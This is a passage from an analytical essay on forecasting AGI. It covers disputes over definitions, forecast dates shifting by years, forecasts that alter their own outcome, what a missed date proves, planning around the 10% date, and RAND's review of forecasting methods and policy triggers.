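Vannacci's argument proves too much, because it implies that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of cells. Knowing how a model was trained also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem. Marcus's objection is better, because AI agents still fail at a lot of ordinary office work that their exam results suggest they can do.

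More evidence is unlikely to settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the word should mean. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, which arguably reaches the highest tier, but *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a paper by Marcus and two colleagues, had already argued that correct solutions to open problems are not enough. The disagreement is a reason to define a milestone before dating it, but it doesn't affect forecasts that already have a clear test. Even if Chen and his colleagues are entirely right, the date when machines can do every job would still be unknown.

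### A prediction nobody can grade

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts to be graded in next year's review. One of them, that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents, will be easy to check. The last will be harder to check because it reads, in full, "AGI 2027," and doesn't specify what would count as AGI.

The same forecast of AGI can be certain, about as likely as not, or very unlikely, depending on the definition of AGI. By the standard of the *Nature* article, AGI had arrived before anyone made the forecast. If AGI means TED-AI, the AI Futures Project gives it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The experts on the LEAP panel, who have the most precise definition, gave it only about a 20% chance by 2039.

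Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), contrasts this with one of the previous year's failed predictions. The State of AI Report had predicted that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from purchases completed by AI agents. Agents did start to buy things, but no retailer reported such a share, and readers learned roughly how small the market still was. Lee also gives the argument for leaving AGI undefined, that the choice of definition determines the answer. That seems a better argument for grading the prediction under several definitions than for having none.

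### Dates that move by years

Forecasts also change a lot from one year to the next. During 2025, the Metaculus date for AGI moved back 28 months, from July 2031 to November 2033, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Analysts had concluded that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from running them for longer on each problem. Companies could not repeat that gain without far more chips. Early in 2026, many experts returned to shorter forecasts and said that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

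AI itself improved much more steadily than this. The objection is therefore that naming one year hides how much the date depends on inputs nobody has measured well, when reasonable changes to those inputs move the date by years. The uplift method has the same weakness, since a difference that few programmers would notice can move its date by almost a year.

A tenfold change in estimates of the brain's efficiency moves the date in Cotra's model by only about two and a half years. Some critics overstate this effect, including Sarma and colleagues, who write that modest changes to these estimates can move the date by decades.

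The objection is valid against a forecast that gives only a year, but not against one that gives a range and explains what would change it. It is also not a reason to expect AGI late, although people often use it as one. If the inputs are uncertain enough that AGI could arrive five years after the median date, it could usually also arrive well before that date.

### Forecasts that alter their outcome

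Unlike predicting an eclipse, forecasting AGI can change when it arrives. A forecast can attract investors and researchers, frighten a rival government into a race, or persuade people to slow down.

Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts with Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became the baseline for the semiconductor industry's plans. Companies knew they would fall behind if they missed it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI similarly distorts political debates about AI's effects on society and makes the industry's present course look inevitable. Company leaders who gain from early dates have an obvious reason to encourage this impression.

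The comparison with Moore's law is imperfect, because the chip industry's roadmaps gave suppliers technical targets for each generation. "AGI by 2030" includes no such targets. It can still attract investment, and the large technology companies were already spending over $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure in 2025.

A forecaster can allow for this influence. Suppose that people expect AGI in 2040, and that it would really arrive in 2034 if they went on expecting that. Suppose also that each year by which a new forecast brings expectations forward attracts enough investment to bring AGI forward by 0.2 years. If everyone believes the published date $D$, it comes true when

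$$D = 2034 - 0.2\,(2040 - D),$$

which gives mid-2032. If the forecast instead prompts a slowdown that delays AGI by 0.2 years for each year, the minus sign becomes a plus and the answer is 2035. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have estimated the real effect. But unless the response is very strong, a forecast can influence events and still be accurate.

Whether to publish a forecast is a harder question. Withholding it would not hide much from AI companies, which make their own forecasts, but would leave the public and smaller governments with only the companies' dates. A forecaster who worries that publishing could start a race can at least state what the forecast assumes about governments, as the AI Futures Project now does.

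### When the year passes

People remember a year much better than a probability. If a forecaster warns of dangerous AI and names 2027, and that year passes without incident, many people will conclude that the danger was imaginary. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2025. On Epoch AI's index, AI was improving about twice as fast as before April 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was in the middle of that faster trend. Yet according to 80,000 Hours, a story spread among journalists and academics that GPT-5 was a failure and that AI progress had more or less stopped.

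A missed date is some evidence against the forecaster. How much depends on the probability that the forecaster gave. Take someone who thinks two views equally likely, a fast one that gives TED-AI a 50% chance before 2028 and a slow one that gives it 5%. If 2027 ends without TED-AI, the chance that the fast view is right falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 34\%.$$

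That makes the fast view less credible but falls far short of refuting it. If the fast view had given only 13%, a typical figure for a single most likely year, the chance that it is right would fall from 50% to 48%.

Forecast dates also move later for innocent reasons. The invented forecast with a median of 2032 gave 6% to 2027 and 13% to 2028. If both years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves to about 2035 because the early possibilities are gone. To an outsider, this looks like changing the forecast to avoid admitting a mistake. Sometimes it is, and a forecaster who keeps promising AGI next year deserves less trust each time.

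A warning about AI can be right even if it names the wrong year, as long as it doesn't depend on the year. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) is broadly sympathetic to sceptics of imminent superintelligence. But he argues that their best arguments show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, become less powerful, and change the world more gradually than enthusiasts expect, not that it will develop in a different direction. This is fair, but speed is a large part of the warning, because a country can do many things to adapt in thirty years that it can't do in three.

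### The 10% date

Some campaigners for a global pause want people to plan around the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the median year. They argue that AGI might kill everyone, that nobody would accept a 10% chance of that, and that safeguards must therefore be ready by the 10% date. Planning for the median means accepting an even chance that AGI arrives before the safeguards are ready.

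The choice makes a big difference, as three forecasts show.

| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023, all tasks (HLMI) | 2027 | 2047 |
| AI researchers in 2023, all occupations (FAOL) | 2037 | 2116 |
| Eli Lifland in December 2025, Automated Coder | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 |

The wording of the question affects the 10% date much less than the median, as the first two rows show. Supporters of the 10% date could make more of this advantage.

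The main drawback of using the 10% date is that it makes the problem of missed dates worse. If the forecasts are well calibrated, nine out of ten of these dates will pass without the predicted AI arriving, and few voters will be patient with that. The 10% date also hides disagreement. The first and last rows of the table both give 2027, but their medians are about fifteen years apart.

The right threshold depends on what a measure costs and how much damage it would prevent, so 10% won't suit every decision. It might be 2% for cheap outside testing and 30% for an expensive programme. Extinction would push the threshold very low, but then the argument supports acting on the 1% date as much as the 10% date. The argument also needs a milestone that is actually dangerous, and a system could pass all four of the Metaculus tests for weakly general AI without threatening anybody. The sensible course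 is to publish the 10% date next to the median and let people use the one that fits their decision.

### What a stated year is good for

The strongest reason to name a year is that other people can then check whether it was wrong. AI researchers expected AI to solve a problem like Navier–Stokes in about 2054. That forecast was terrible but useful, because the size of the error shows how badly they misunderstood progress in mathematics. If they had said "not for a long time", they could still defend the forecast.

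A forecaster who has to name a year must also choose the assumptions behind it, and if these are published, other people can check and correct them in a way they can't correct a feeling that AGI is close. titotal could find the faults in the *AI 2027* calculations only because the team had published its equations and code. The team then corrected several of those faults.

Rough dates can help with planning, even for someone who doesn't believe in any particular year for AGI. 80,000 Hours expects 2028 to 2032 to be something of a make-or-break period. Until then, the AI industry can grow quickly by taking chips, electricity and staff from the rest of the economy. By 2032 there will be little left to take, and the next model might cost $1 trillion or more to train, so progress will probably slow if AGI has not arrived.

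People who refuse to name a year usually still rely on a forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, advise governments to plan for AI to spread over decades. That is a forecast with a wide range, and it deserves the same scrutiny as a forecast of 2027.

### RAND's review

In RAND's review of the field, Sarma and colleagues take a position between the forecasters and their critics. They compared four methods of forecasting AGI and one indirect source of evidence. Language models wrote most of the review's text in late 2025, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

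| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Respondents know the technology | Wording moves the dates, and nobody has a record on AGI |
| Forecasting sites and prediction markets | Quick to react, and accurate on short, clear questions | Need a checkable and therefore narrower test |
| Models based on computing power | Assumptions are open to inspection | Key inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude |
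| Extending trends | Uses observed data | Cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau |
| Companies' investment | Investors risk real money | Rivalry and the companies' own claims also drive it |

Those who argue against naming a year distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. In war games RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

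Their harshest findings are about validation. No AGI forecast has reached its predicted date, so nobody knows who is good at making them. Small teams build the influential forecasting models, and outsiders have not systematically replicated them. Companies can also be too involved in the tests used to measure their AI systems. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, but the mathematicians who contributed did not know this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

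Sarma and colleagues rate forecasts of specific years as low in robustness, and the general shift towards earlier dates as high. They rate the shift highly because several independent methods moved the same way. But the methods are less independent than this implies, because survey respondents, forecasters and modellers all saw the same new AI systems, and many read each other's work. Their review also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts.

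The review's main advice is to prepare for several possible futures instead of arguing over when AGI will arrive, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Governments should invest in what is useful in all of those futures, such as technical staff and the ability to test AI, and decide in advance which events will make them reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such events: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They don't want either to trigger a policy automatically, because AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and people always disputed their meaning at the time.

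Both triggers are already close, less than a year after RAND published the advice. By November 2026 the best model measured could do software tasks about a week long, and Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August. If either figure doubled once more, it would reach its trigger or come very close.

Triggers also don't remove the need for dates, because a government has to set them early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build and must be ready when AI can do tasks that take a person a year, or 2,000 hours. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold in three years, so the trigger should be at 57 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold, and the trigger should be at

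$$\frac{2{,}000}{512} \approx 3.9 \text{ hours}.$$

The best models passed that length in the second half of 2025, before the review came out.
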